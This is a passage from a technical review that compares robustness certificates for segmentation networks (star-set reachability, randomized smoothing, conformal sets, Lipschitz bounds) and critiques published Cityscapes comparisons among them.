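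Some pixels are therefore unknown only because the intervals are too wide. It is hard to say how many, because the check covers a single image, network and attack. Hashemi and colleagues attribute this narrow scope to the time a million runs take. Doing 100,000 runs on each of ten images would have taken about as long and shown whether the factor of two is typical.

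## What the three kinds of certificate promise

A star-set verifier, SegCertify and the conformal method can all report that 95% of an image's pixels are certified at the same radius, but the result means something different for each method. The guarantees differ in which network they cover, whether they hold for every altered image or only for most of them, and how they depend on chance.

### The guarantees written out

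Let $x$ be the original image, $I$ the perturbation set, $f_i$ the base network's label for pixel $i$, $g_i$ the smoothed network's label, and $C$ the set of pixels that the method certifies. Deterministic reachability guarantees that

$$\forall x' \in I,\ \forall i \in C:\quad f_i(x') = f_i(x).$$

This guarantee is deterministic. Tran and colleagues define the reachable set as the outputs for all inputs in the input set, and an over-approximation only adds to it. Barring software errors, a pixel's certificate therefore holds for every input in the set.

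The guarantee from randomized smoothing is

$$\Pr_{\text{noise}}\Big[\forall \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_2 \le R,\ \forall i \in C:\quad g_i(x+\delta) = g_i(x)\Big] \ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

The probability is over the noise that SegCertify samples while certifying the image, not over perturbations. If the sample is representative, the certificate holds for every perturbation within the radius, including one that an attacker designs after reading the certificate.

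A conformal reachable set guarantees that

$$\Pr_{\text{calibration}}\Big[\Pr_{x' \sim \mathcal W}\big[\forall i \in C:\ f_i(x') = f_i(x)\big] \ge 1-\epsilon\Big] \ \ge\ \delta_2,$$

where $\mathcal W$ is the distribution from which the user draws altered images, $1-\epsilon$ is the coverage and $\delta_2$ is the confidence. A probability over random draws has replaced "for every altered image".

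| | Deterministic reachability | Randomized smoothing | Conformal reachable set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network covered | base | smoothed | base |
| Altered images covered | all in the set | all within the radius | a stated share of random draws |
| Role of chance | none | up to 0.1% risk per image of any false certificate | 0.3% risk per image that the share is lower than stated |

(The percentages are the settings in SegCertify's experiments and most of the conformal ones.)

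When Hashemi and colleagues compare smoothing with their own method, they change the order of the quantifiers in its guarantee. In their version, each altered image within the radius separately keeps its certified labels with high probability. Fischer and colleagues prove the stronger claim that, with high probability, all of these images keep their certified labels at once. If different noise draws made the certificate fail for different perturbations, each perturbation could be safe 99.9% of the time and an attacker could still always find one that works. Fischer and colleagues' proof rules this out because the certificate can fail only through a wrong estimate of a pixel's share of votes on the original image, and that share doesn't depend on the perturbation.

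The smoothing theorem guarantees only that the top class's share stays above one half on every image within the radius. Hashemi and colleagues also overstate this guarantee, saying that the share stays above the threshold $\tau$.

The conformal method has a similar mismatch. Hashemi and colleagues define a robust pixel as one whose label stays the same under *all* permitted perturbations, but their algorithm counts a pixel as robust when its sampled logit intervals don't overlap. The robustness values of a conformal method and a star-set verifier therefore measure different things, even though they share a name and a formula.

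At 99% coverage, an attacker who picks one altered image at random has at most a 1% chance of changing any certified label. With 100 random picks, the bound rises to 63%. The guarantee doesn't apply to an attacker who follows the network's gradient, because that attacker isn't picking at random.

### One straight boundary

A case simple enough to solve exactly shows how much this matters. Suppose the base network's label for one pixel depends on a single flat boundary, with road on one side and pavement on the other. The image lies on the road side, at distance $d$ from the boundary, and the certificate should cover every perturbation of $\ell_2$ length up to $r$. The shortest perturbation that flips the label is perpendicular to the boundary and has length $d$, so the pixel should be certified exactly when $d > r$.

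Write $u$ for the direction towards the boundary, as a vector of length 1. A perturbation $\delta$ flips the label when $u^\top\delta > d$.

Over a ball of radius $r$, the largest value of $u^\top\delta$ is $r$, so a reachability verifier that handles the ball exactly correctly certifies the pixel when $d > r$. Star sets can't represent a ball, so they have to enclose it in a shape with flat sides, and a bad choice of shape can make the certificate much weaker. The smallest box containing the ball also contains perturbations of length $\sqrt n\, r$, where $n$ is the number of values in the image. A full Cityscapes image has 6,291,456 values, so $\sqrt n$ is about 2508. If the boundary depends equally on all of them, a verifier using the box can certify the pixel only when $d$ exceeds about $2508\,r$.

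Smoothing also gets the right answer. The component of the noise along $u$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the base network says road on a share $p = \Phi(d/\sigma)$ of the noisy copies. Putting this into the radius formula gives $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p) = d$, the true distance. With exact shares, SegCertify certifies the pixel exactly when $d$ exceeds its radius. (The smoothed and base networks agree on every image here, since the majority says road whenever the image is on the road side. With curved boundaries they can differ.)

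Finite samples make SegCertify stricter, so the error is on the safe side. With 100 noisy copies, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$, a Cityscapes pixel needs 98 votes under the Bonferroni correction. For an even chance of getting them, the image has to be about 0.48 from the boundary, nearly three times the certified radius of 0.17. With 1,000 copies, a distance of 0.24 is enough.

The conformal method draws its altered images uniformly from the ball. A random direction in $n$ dimensions has almost nothing in common with any fixed direction, and the component of a uniform draw along $u$ is close to normal with standard deviation $r/\sqrt n$. The probability of crossing the boundary is therefore about

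$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt n\,\frac{d}{r}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-2508\,\frac{d}{r}\right).$$

This probability drops below 1% once $d$ exceeds $0.00093\,r$. A conformal certificate with 99% coverage is therefore true for the pixel whenever the boundary is more than about 0.1% of the radius away. If $r = 0.17$ and $d = 0.01$, an attacker can flip the label with a change 17 times shorter than the radius, while a random draw crosses the boundary with a probability of around $10^{-4700}$.

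The certificate is correct, because random draws don't change the label, but it is a mistake to read its radius like the radius of a smoothing certificate.

The gap remains even if the sampled set is loose. With intervals ten times wider than necessary, the method would mark pixels unknown only if their boundary lay within about 1% of $r$. Covering the whole map at once doesn't help much either. Hashemi and colleagues analyse Cityscapes on a map of 131,072 pixels. If each pixel had its own boundary in an unrelated direction, all at the same distance, 99% joint coverage would still need a distance of only about 0.2% of $r$. Drawing more samples wouldn't help in practice, because a draw crosses a boundary at 1% of $r$ with a probability of about $10^{-138}$.

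About 99.8% of uniform draws from this ball have a length within one part in a million of $r$, but they point in directions that hardly affect the label.

Real networks have curved boundaries, and a pixel might be vulnerable in so many directions that random draws find some of them, but this seems unlikely to be typical at small radii. Fischer and colleagues attacked an ordinary HRNetV2 on a street scene with 100 gradient steps, limiting the change to an $\ell_2$ length of 0.16. In their main illustration, which they picked by hand, the resulting segmentation is very different from the correct one. A random change of the same length moves a typical value by about a sixtieth of a grey level and is unlikely to flip more than a few borderline pixels.

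#### Fewer dimensions

The gap between random and worst-case changes comes from the number of free coefficients, so it nearly disappears when the perturbation set has few of them. For a boundary that depends equally on all the coefficients, the table shows how far the boundary must be from the centre of the set for a certificate at the stated coverage to be true. Distances are given as a share of the furthest that the set reaches in that direction.

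| Perturbation set | Free coefficients | 99% coverage | 99.9% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\ell_2$ ball, Cityscapes | 6,291,456 | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| $\ell_2$ ball, CamVid | 2,073,600 | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| $\ell_2$ ball, lung X-ray | 262,144 | 0.45% | 0.60% |
| Darkening 6% of pixels, CamVid | 124,416 | 0.38% | 0.51% |
| $\ell_\infty$ box, retinal scan | 92,416 | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| Darkening five grey pixels | 5 | 59% | 74% |
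| One brightness coefficient | 1 | 98% | 99.8% |

For a change in overall brightness, a sampled set is almost as good as a proof. For anything that moves a whole image freely, it isn't close. (For the $\ell_2$ balls the direction makes no difference. In a box, a boundary that depends on only a few coefficients behaves like the bottom rows.)

The earlier version of the conformal method, in which Hashemi and colleagues trained a small surrogate network, can do better on this test than its replacement. Star sets compute the surrogate's outputs for every permitted input. If the surrogate had learned the flat boundary correctly, its star would extend to the worst case, and the method would leave a vulnerable pixel unknown. Only the estimate of the surrogate's errors would depend on sampling. Replacing the surrogate with clipping let the method handle whole-image perturbations, but the clipping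 method builds its set entirely from sampled outputs, so no part of it covers the worst case. Both versions have the same formal guarantee.

### Robust conformal inference

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a uniform distribution over the perturbations. They propose extending the method to the worst-case distribution in future work by switching to *robust* conformal inference, which they expect to be easy and to have modest drawbacks.

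Robust conformal inference keeps its coverage when new data come from a somewhat different distribution than the calibration data. The user limits how different the two distributions may be, and the method compensates by using a higher-ranked calibration score as its threshold, which widens the set modestly. In a simplified version, the new distribution may make any group of outputs at most ten times as likely. If 0.1% of outputs fall outside the set under the calibration distribution, then at most 1% fall outside it under any permitted distribution.

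An adversary changes the distribution much more. With a boundary at 1% of $r$, an attacker turns an event of probability $10^{-138}$ into a certainty. The limit would have to allow a factor of $10^{138}$, and no calibration batch could show that random draws fall outside the set rarely enough to compensate for that factor. The usual measures of difference between distributions have the same problem. If an attacker always submits one particular image, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the attacker's distribution from the uniform distribution is infinite, because the attacker's distribution is concentrated on a single point.

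The proposed remedy protects against the worst distribution near the uniform one, which is a much weaker guarantee than protection against the worst image. Loosening the limit on distance from uniform to include every distribution on the perturbation set would restore the worst-case claim. But a finite sample puts no upper bound on the scores outside it, so the output set would have to contain every possible output and would certify nothing.

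Changing the sampling distribution might be more useful. The guarantee holds for any distribution, so one could start from random points in the ball, run some steps of a gradient attack from each, and calibrate on the results. The certificate would then cover that attack with a random start. It could still fail under a stronger attack, and each sample would take many runs of the network instead of one.

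### Perturbation sizes on one scale

Comparing certificates also requires perturbations in the same units, and the papers use two scales for pixel values. Fischer and colleagues use 0 to 1. Hashemi and colleagues use the same scale but write perturbation levels as fractions of 255, so their CamVid radii of 0.196 and 0.588 are 50/255 and 150/255. Pal and colleagues use 0 to 255, and their property files contain limits such as 253 to 254. Tran and colleagues avoid the issue in their VGG experiments by specifying the input set as a fraction of the way from a photograph to its attacked copy.

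Pal and colleagues measure perturbations on a different scale from the smoothing radii. Darkening five pixels by one grey level has an $\ell_2$ length of 2.24 on their scale. Without conversion, this looks about 13 times as large as a smoothing radius of 0.17, but on the same scale it is about one-nineteenth as large.

Many networks also rescale colours internally, typically by dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.22. A radius of 0.17 measured after that step would be only about 0.04 on the original image. Fischer and colleagues define the noise as added to the image before any such rescaling.

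The table converts the perturbation sets in the main experiments to the scale from 0 to 1.

| Perturbation set | Values that may change | Largest change to one value, in grey levels | Largest $\ell_2$ distance from the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, five pixels darkened | 5 | 1 | 0.009 |
| SegCertify on Cityscapes, $\sigma=0.25$, $\tau=0.75$ | 6,291,456 | 43 | 0.17 |
| Carvana U-Net, bound of 1/255 | 4,371 | 1 | 0.26 |
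| Conformal set on CamVid, radius 150/255 | 2,073,600 | 150 | 0.59 |
| Carvana U-Net, bound of 3/255 | 4,371 | 3 | 0.78 |
| SegCertify on Cityscapes, $\sigma=0.5$, $\tau=0.95$ | 6,291,456 | 210 | 0.82 |
| Whole Cityscapes image, bound of 1/255 | 6,291,456 | 1 | 9.8 |
| Conformal set on CamVid, 6% of pixels darkened | 124,416 | 255 | over 200 |

The last row assumes that each darkened channel ends up between 0 and 5 grey levels. The altered images are then very far from the original but close to each other, at most 6.9 apart.

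Changing every channel of $k$ colour pixels by 5/255 gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $\tfrac{5}{255}\sqrt{3k}$. A radius of 0.17 covers such a change on up to 24 pixels, and a radius of 0.82 covers it on up to 586, about a 24 by 24 patch in an image of two million pixels. If the attacker must submit an image file with whole grey levels, they can change at most about 1,850 of the 6.3 million values within a radius of 0.17.

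The same radius allows only very small random changes. Rounding a Cityscapes image to whole grey levels, as happens whenever a camera saves a file, changes it by about 2.8 in $\ell_2$ norm, more than three times the largest smoothing radius in the table. A uniform draw from a ball of radius 0.82 changes a typical value by about a twelfth of a grey level, so it barely tests resistance to random disturbance. A conformal certificate would need a radius of around 10 or more to be informative about sensor noise, since noise with a standard deviation of one grey level has an $\ell_2$ norm of 9.8.

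### Certificates in use

Reachability analysis and the conformal method leave the network unchanged. The car runs the same weights at the same speed, about half a second per full Cityscapes image for HRNetV2 on Fischer and colleagues' graphics card, and all the extra computation happens beforehand. With smoothing, the car has to run the network on noisy copies of every image and take a vote over the outputs, even when no certificate is needed.

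For classifiers, Cohen and colleagues give a quick procedure for predicting and a slow one for certifying. Fischer and colleagues use SegCertify for both, because with a fixed threshold both tasks test whether the top class's share exceeds $\tau$. They suggest using fewer copies and accepting a higher error probability when speed matters. However, raising $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.1 only reduces the minimum number of copies for a full Cityscapes image from 75 to 59 at $\tau = 0.75$. The copies don't depend on each other, so many graphics processors could share them, but a car that processes ten images per second would still need over a thousand network runs per second at the published setting of 110 runs per image.

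Errors also add up across images. At ten images per second, a car segments 36,000 images an hour. With $\alpha = 0.001$ per image, up to 36 of them could contain a falsely certified pixel. This may be tolerable, because a false certificate only does harm if someone is attacking that image at that pixel.

Smoothing certifies the image that the car receives, and the certified labels carry over to the original image if an attacker's change is smaller than the radius. A deterministic certificate computed on the received image would allow the same inference about the base network, provided the perturbation set is symmetric, as a ball is. The darkening sets are not symmetric, since they depend on which pixels were bright to begin with. A conformal certificate doesn't allow this inference against an attacker, because the original image is one particular point in the ball around the received image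 and need not be a random draw from it.

Among the deterministic certificates, only the Lipschitz one, which takes a tenth of a second, is close to fast enough to run while the network is in use. Star sets took 44 minutes or more on kidney scans. The conformal method takes about 3.5 minutes per Cityscapes image at 99% coverage, using 921 calibration samples. These methods are therefore tools for testing a network before use, and each proof covers only one test image and its altered versions, not the next image the camera takes.

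Ordinary statistics can extend a verifier's results from test images to new ones. Suppose a verifier checks 200 test images and all of them meet some requirement, such as 95% robust pixels. If they are a random sample of the images the network will see, one can be 95% confident that at least 98.5% of future images would also meet it. This bound describes images on average, and it becomes less reliable when the weather, the city or the scanner changes. Smoothing does not depend on a representative sample because it certifies each image as it arrives, though it may abstain on much of an image taken in unfamiliar conditions.

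## Published comparisons on the same benchmarks

Two papers compare results from different certification methods on Cityscapes. Hashemi and colleagues compare their conformal method with two smoothing methods. The conformal method leaves a hundred times fewer pixels uncertified, but the methods certify different things. Massena and colleagues compare Lipschitz networks with smoothing.

### Conformal sets against smoothing

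Hashemi et al. took six combinations of noise level $\sigma$ and threshold $\tau$ from the experiments of Anani et al. Each combination gives a certified radius $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. For each radius, they drew random images from the $\ell_2$ ball around each of 200 Cityscapes images, computed a conformal box for HRNetV2, and counted the pixels that stayed unknown. For the smoothing methods, they copied the abstention rates that Anani et al. had published. The last three columns show the percentage of uncertifiable pixels.

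| Radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Threshold $\tau$ | Conformal box | AdaptiveCertify | SegCertify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1686 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0642 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.2226 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.0676 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.3372 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.0705 | 15 | 26 |
| 0.4112 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.0727 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.5428 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.0732 | 18 | 22 |
| 0.8224 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.0758 | 28 | 39 |

The conformal method took 210 seconds per image in every setting. It used the plain box, because the surrogate-based version gave about the same result and took longer. The comparison therefore doesn't test the clipping block, the paper's main contribution.

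In the original table, the SegCertify column wrongly cites Fiacchini and Alamo (2021), a paper on reachable sets of linear systems. This is probably a slip, since that paper comes directly before SegCertify's in the bibliography. The error doesn't affect the numbers.

#### What the comparison holds equal

All three columns use the same radii and the same architecture, HRNetV2 with the W48 backbone, but the guarantees differ. SegCertify certifies the smoothed network against every perturbation within the radius, while the conformal method certifies the base network against random perturbations. Random perturbations almost never change a label, as the example with one straight boundary showed, so a tiny percentage is expected even from a fragile network.

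In the conformal column, the share of unknown pixels also grows by only 18% from the first row to the last, while the radius grows by a factor of 4.9. Small perturbations change the logits roughly in proportion to their size, so the intervals should become about five times wider, and the number of pixels whose top two logits have overlapping intervals should grow by a similar factor. Most of the unknown pixels therefore seem to have a cause that doesn't depend on the radius. One possible cause is rounding in the network's arithmetic, since a random draw at the smallest radius changes a typical value by only a sixtieth of a grey level. If so, the column is a poor measure of robustness, even to random noise.

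It is unclear whether the two studies used the same network weights. Anani and colleagues used the weights that SegCertify's developers had trained on noisy images. Hashemi and colleagues write that they used "the same" HRNetV2 model trained on Cityscapes but don't mention training on noisy images, so they may mean only the same architecture.

Fischer and colleagues badly damaged an ordinary HRNetV2's segmentation of a street scene with an attack of length 0.16, which is within the smallest radius in the table. If Hashemi and colleagues used ordinary weights, an attacker could probably change far more than 0.064% of the labels on such an image. If they used the noise-trained weights, they certified a network that had already lost about 30% of its mIoU to noise training, which only smoothing needs.

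The two methods use different output resolutions. SegCertify certifies all 2,097,152 pixels of the full map, while the conformal box covers the network's logits at 256 by 512, or 131,072 pixels. On the smaller map, 0.0642% is about 84 pixels and 0.0758% is about 99, and each of these pixels corresponds to a block of 16 pixels in the full map.

A certificate on the small map carries over to only part of the large one. The usual way to enlarge the map is to compute each new logit as a weighted average of up to four neighbouring ones. If all four neighbours are certified as road, the pixels between them are road too, because the average of the road logits stays above the average of every other class. If some neighbours are certified as road and others as pavement, the certificates don't determine the labels of the pixels between them, which are the boundary pixels where SegCertify abstains most.

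Hashemi and colleagues could have closed this gap without new samples by applying the same weighted averages to the ends of the logit intervals. The share of unknown pixels would probably still have been tiny because the intervals are so narrow.

The stated confidence levels also differ, at 99.9% for SegCertify and 99.7% for the conformal method. On Cityscapes, the conformal method guarantees only 99% coverage, compared with 99.9% on the other datasets. The lower coverage may be due to computing time. Running 200 images at six radii takes 70 hours at 210 seconds per run, and using 8,000 calibration samples instead of 921 would have taken about 25 days.

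Hashemi and colleagues don't list times for the other two methods, so the 210 seconds can't be compared with them. The numbers of network runs are easier to compare. The conformal box needs 921 runs for calibration, plus some for training, while SegCertify used 110 runs in the first three settings and 510 in the others.

#### The caveat

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the guarantees differ, because theirs assumes that perturbations are uniformly distributed. In the abstract, they claim that their method is much less conservative than the state of the art in segmentation, without mentioning that the guarantee is different. A method is less conservative than another if it proves more of the same statement, but these methods prove different statements.

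Running a gradient attack within each ball and counting how many of the certified pixels change their label would help to interpret the table. A hundred attack steps would take less time than the 921 calibration runs.

### Why SegCertify's figures differ from its own paper

The SegCertify percentages in the table differ from both the full-size and the shrunken-image results in the original paper. The next table compares the abstention rates and certified accuracy from the rerun by Anani and colleagues, which Hashemi and colleagues copied, with those Fischer and colleagues published in 2021. The shrunken images are at half scale for the first three radii and quarter scale for the others.

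| Radius | Rerun, full size | 2021 paper, full size | 2021 paper, shrunken image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.17 | 7%, accuracy 0.89 | 11%, accuracy 0.88 | 6%, accuracy 0.88 |
| 0.22 | 14%, accuracy 0.81 | 20%, accuracy 0.78 | 8%, accuracy 0.87 |
| 0.34 | 26%, accuracy 0.41 | 40%, accuracy 0.34 | 10%, accuracy 0.86 |
| 0.41 | 12%, accuracy 0.86 | – | 11%, accuracy 0.83 |
| 0.52 | 22%, accuracy 0.76 | – | 12%, accuracy 0.83 |
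| 0.82 | 39%, accuracy 0.36 | – | 20%, accuracy 0.77 |

The two full-size columns use the same weights, noise levels and numbers of copies, but the rerun abstains on a third fewer pixels. The choice of images is a likely reason. The rerun used the first 200 images, while the 2021 paper used every fifth image, 100 in all. Cityscapes files are sorted by city, so the first 200 probably show fewer cities. The two groups may also have differed in how they treated pixels that the benchmark ignores. The correction for multiple tests can't explain the gap, because Anani and colleagues used Bonferroni's method, which never certifies more pixels than the Holm correction in the 2021 paper.

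The mIoU values also differ between the two papers. At a radius of 0.17, Fischer and colleagues report a certified mIoU of 0.59, while the rerun gives 0.37. Even without certification, the same weights have an mIoU of 0.57 in one paper and 0.39 in the other, although the accuracies are nearly equal, at 0.91 and 0.90. The two groups probably average the score differently over classes and images, so their mIoU values can't be compared.

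The shrunken-image column is the fairer baseline, because shrinking brings heavy noise closer to the level the network was trained on. Hashemi and colleagues used the full-size rerun, so they compared their method with a weaker version of SegCertify. The gap at the largest radius would have been about half as large against the better version, though still more than a factor of 250.

#### The missing accuracy

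Hashemi and colleagues report no accuracy beside their percentages, so their results don't show how many of the certified labels are wrong. At a noise level of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.75, SegCertify abstains on 26% of the pixels and certifies about three quarters of the image, but only 41% of the pixels are certified and correct. It therefore certifies roughly a third of the image with the wrong label.

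AdaptiveCertify's lower percentages need a different correction because it certifies some pixels only as "vehicle" or "human", while the other two methods always give fine labels.

The conformal method's box leaves out less than 0.08% of the pixels, so its certified accuracy on the small map should be within 0.08 percentage points of the base network's ordinary accuracy. At full size, the base network's ordinary accuracy is 0.97 with ordinary weights and 0.91 with noise-trained weights. The conformal method looks better than anything smoothing achieves, but only for random perturbations.

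### Lipschitz networks against smoothing

The Lipschitz certificate of Massena and colleagues is a better comparison with smoothing, because both certificates hold for every perturbation within an $\ell_2$ radius. The Lipschitz certificate follows directly from the gap between a pixel's top two logits.

During training, Massena and colleagues constrain the linear layers and replace batch normalisation, which can stretch small differences, with a version that only subtracts the mean. They also rescale skip connections, because a change in the input passes through both branches. If each branch passes on a change of length 1 and the network puts their outputs side by side, the combined change can have length $\sqrt 2$, so they divide the result by $\sqrt 2$. If the network adds the branches, they divide by 2. In one test on small images, training with these constraints was 2.4 times slower than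 ordinary training with 30 images per batch, but only 9% slower with 100.

They compared this network with SegCertify on an unconstrained DeepLabV3 that they trained on noisy images. Both used Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Every abstention counts as an error in certified accuracy.

| Radius | Method | Runs per image | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
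| 0.10 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | SegCertify, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 |
| 0.10 | SegCertify, $\sigma = 0.2$ | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, $\sigma = 0.4$ | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, $\sigma = 0.2$ | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 |

With enough copies, smoothing is slightly better at a radius of 0.1 and 7.5 points better at 0.17, but it takes about 600 times as long. The last row agrees fairly well with the other two papers, which report certified accuracies of 0.88 and 0.89 at this radius with HRNetV2.

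Smoothing does poorly in the rows with 60 copies because the sample is too small. With a million pixels, a radius of 0.17 and $\sigma = 0.3$, a pixel needs 62 unanimous copies to pass the test, so 60 copies certify nothing. The lowest noise level in the experiment that can work with 60 copies is 0.4, and the network segments images with that much noise poorly. Doubling the number of copies allowed a noise level of 0.2 and more than doubled the certified accuracy.

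Those 60 extra copies added only 3 seconds, or about 0.05 seconds each. At that rate, all 120 runs take about 6 seconds. The remaining 57 seconds probably go mostly to computing the p-values, which Massena and colleagues mention as a significant part of the running time. Most of that time is avoidable, and without it the Lipschitz network would be about 60 times as fast instead of 600, though still the only one of the two fast enough to process live video.

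#### Counting pixels together

The two methods also count certified pixels differently, which favours the Lipschitz network. SegCertify certifies each pixel separately, while Massena and colleagues bound how many pixels a single perturbation can change. Suppose every pixel in an image has a certified radius of 0.01 and the attacker has a budget of 0.1. Pixel-by-pixel counting would give zero certified pixels, because every radius is smaller than the budget. But the squared radii of the flipped pixels can add up to at most $0.1^2$, so one perturbation can flip at most 100 pixels, and Massena and colleagues would count nearly the whole image as certified.

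Both numbers are valid, but the Lipschitz guarantee doesn't identify which pixels are safe. A fair comparison would require certifying the Lipschitz network's pixels individually, as smoothing does, or computing a collective certificate for smoothing.

The collective count also gives little information about small objects, because an attacker can use the entire perturbation budget on one class. Massena and colleagues computed a guaranteed minimum IoU for people in Cityscapes of 47% without an attack, 32% at a radius of 0.01, 11% at 0.05 and 4% at 0.1. At the radius where the network keeps at least 81.8% of all pixels correct, the certificate allows nearly every pedestrian to disappear, although the true worst case may be better.

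#### Accuracy without an attack

The constraint also lowers ordinary accuracy. Massena and colleagues trained the same architecture on Cityscapes with and without the constraint, both times for the highest accuracy. The network reached 92.1% pixel accuracy and 51.8% mIoU with it, compared with 94.4% and 64.6% without it. But this constrained network was too fragile to certify at useful radii. For the certificates, they changed the temperature of the training loss, which increased the logit gaps but lowered accuracy.

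Massena and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz networks can't yet match smoothed networks that use many noisy copies or a diffusion model, and that the two approaches are at opposite ends of a trade-off between computing time and performance. Their results show, however, that a deterministic guarantee for a million pixels can be obtained without computing a reachable set if one can choose how to train the network.

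### Two certificates for one network

The Cityscapes comparison uses a different network for each method, so smoothing's advantage could come from a better network or from a tighter certificate. To separate the two, Massena and colleagues ran SegCertify on the Lipschitz network. They used 128 by 128 pixel images from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset and a radius of 0.1. For each number of noisy copies, they chose the best noise level for SegCertify.

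SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to certify more than the Lipschitz bound did, which made it about 2,000 times slower. On Cityscapes, where it used a network without constraints, it matched the bound with only 80 copies. The datasets differ, but this suggests that much of smoothing's advantage at small sample sizes comes from being able to use a more accurate network.

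The test's arithmetic helps explain the number. Massena and colleagues allowed a 1% chance of error per image, and each image has 16,384 pixels. A radius of 0.1 requires at least 129 copies at a noise level of 0.08, 622 at 0.05, and about 6,700 at 0.035, the lowest level they tried. Low noise preserves the image, so smoothing improves when there are enough copies to use less noise.

This experiment applies a sound deterministic certificate and randomized smoothing to the same segmentation network, in the same norm and at the same radius. However, the Lipschitz bound certifies the network itself, while SegCertify certifies its smoothed version. The Lipschitz result also benefits from collective counting, and the network was designed for one of the two certificates.

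### What a test with a reachability verifier needs

The Pet experiment doesn't include star sets or bound propagation, which work on networks without a built-in Lipschitz constant. The star-set experiments on digits and kidneys don't include smoothing. The deterministic tools ran out of memory on the larger networks that Hashemi and colleagues tried, so a fair test would have to use small images and a small network.

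The two methods also need a common perturbation set. One option is an $\ell_2$ ball, which suits smoothing. A star set would have to enclose the ball in a box, but bound propagation can handle it directly. It produces a linear function $a^\top x + b$ that bounds the margin from below, and the minimum of this function over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$ is

$$a^\top x_0 + b - \epsilon\,\|a\|_2.$$

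If the two inputs in the earlier example move within a ball of radius 0.1 instead of a box, the true lowest margin is still $c$. Bound propagation proves a lower bound of $c - 0.029$, while a star set that encloses the ball in a box proves only $c - 0.1$. Running only star sets would therefore make deterministic verification look weaker than it is.

The other option is an $\ell_\infty$ box, which suits the verifier. Smoothing can cover the box by certifying the smallest $\ell_2$ ball that contains it, which isn't too large for small images. NNV's tutorial verifies an M2NIST image with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.005. The image has 5,376 values, so the box fits inside an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.37. SegCertify can certify that radius with $\sigma = 0.25$ and a threshold of 0.93, which takes at least 210 noisy copies of the image. The ball is much larger than the box, so smoothing has to prove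 more than the verifier does. Running both options would show how much the result depends on the choice of set.

A network trained on noisy images favours smoothing, and one with few ReLUs and average pooling favours the verifier, so the test should run both methods on a network of each kind. It should use the same images at the same output resolution, count unknown and abstained pixels as errors, and report each predictor's accuracy without an attack. Per-pixel counts would work for both methods.

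An attack on the same images would give an upper limit on the number of pixels that any method could certify. If a verifier certified 60% of the pixels and an attack left 62% unchanged, the verifier would be nearly exact. If the attack left 95% unchanged, the verifier would be loose or the attack would be weak.

One could also use the same small network to test how reliable the conformal percentages are under attack, by computing the conformal box for the same perturbation set and counting the pixels that it certifies but an attack flips. The conformal method would run on such a network without changes, and this count would be better evidence of the method's usefulness against an attacker than the Cityscapes table.
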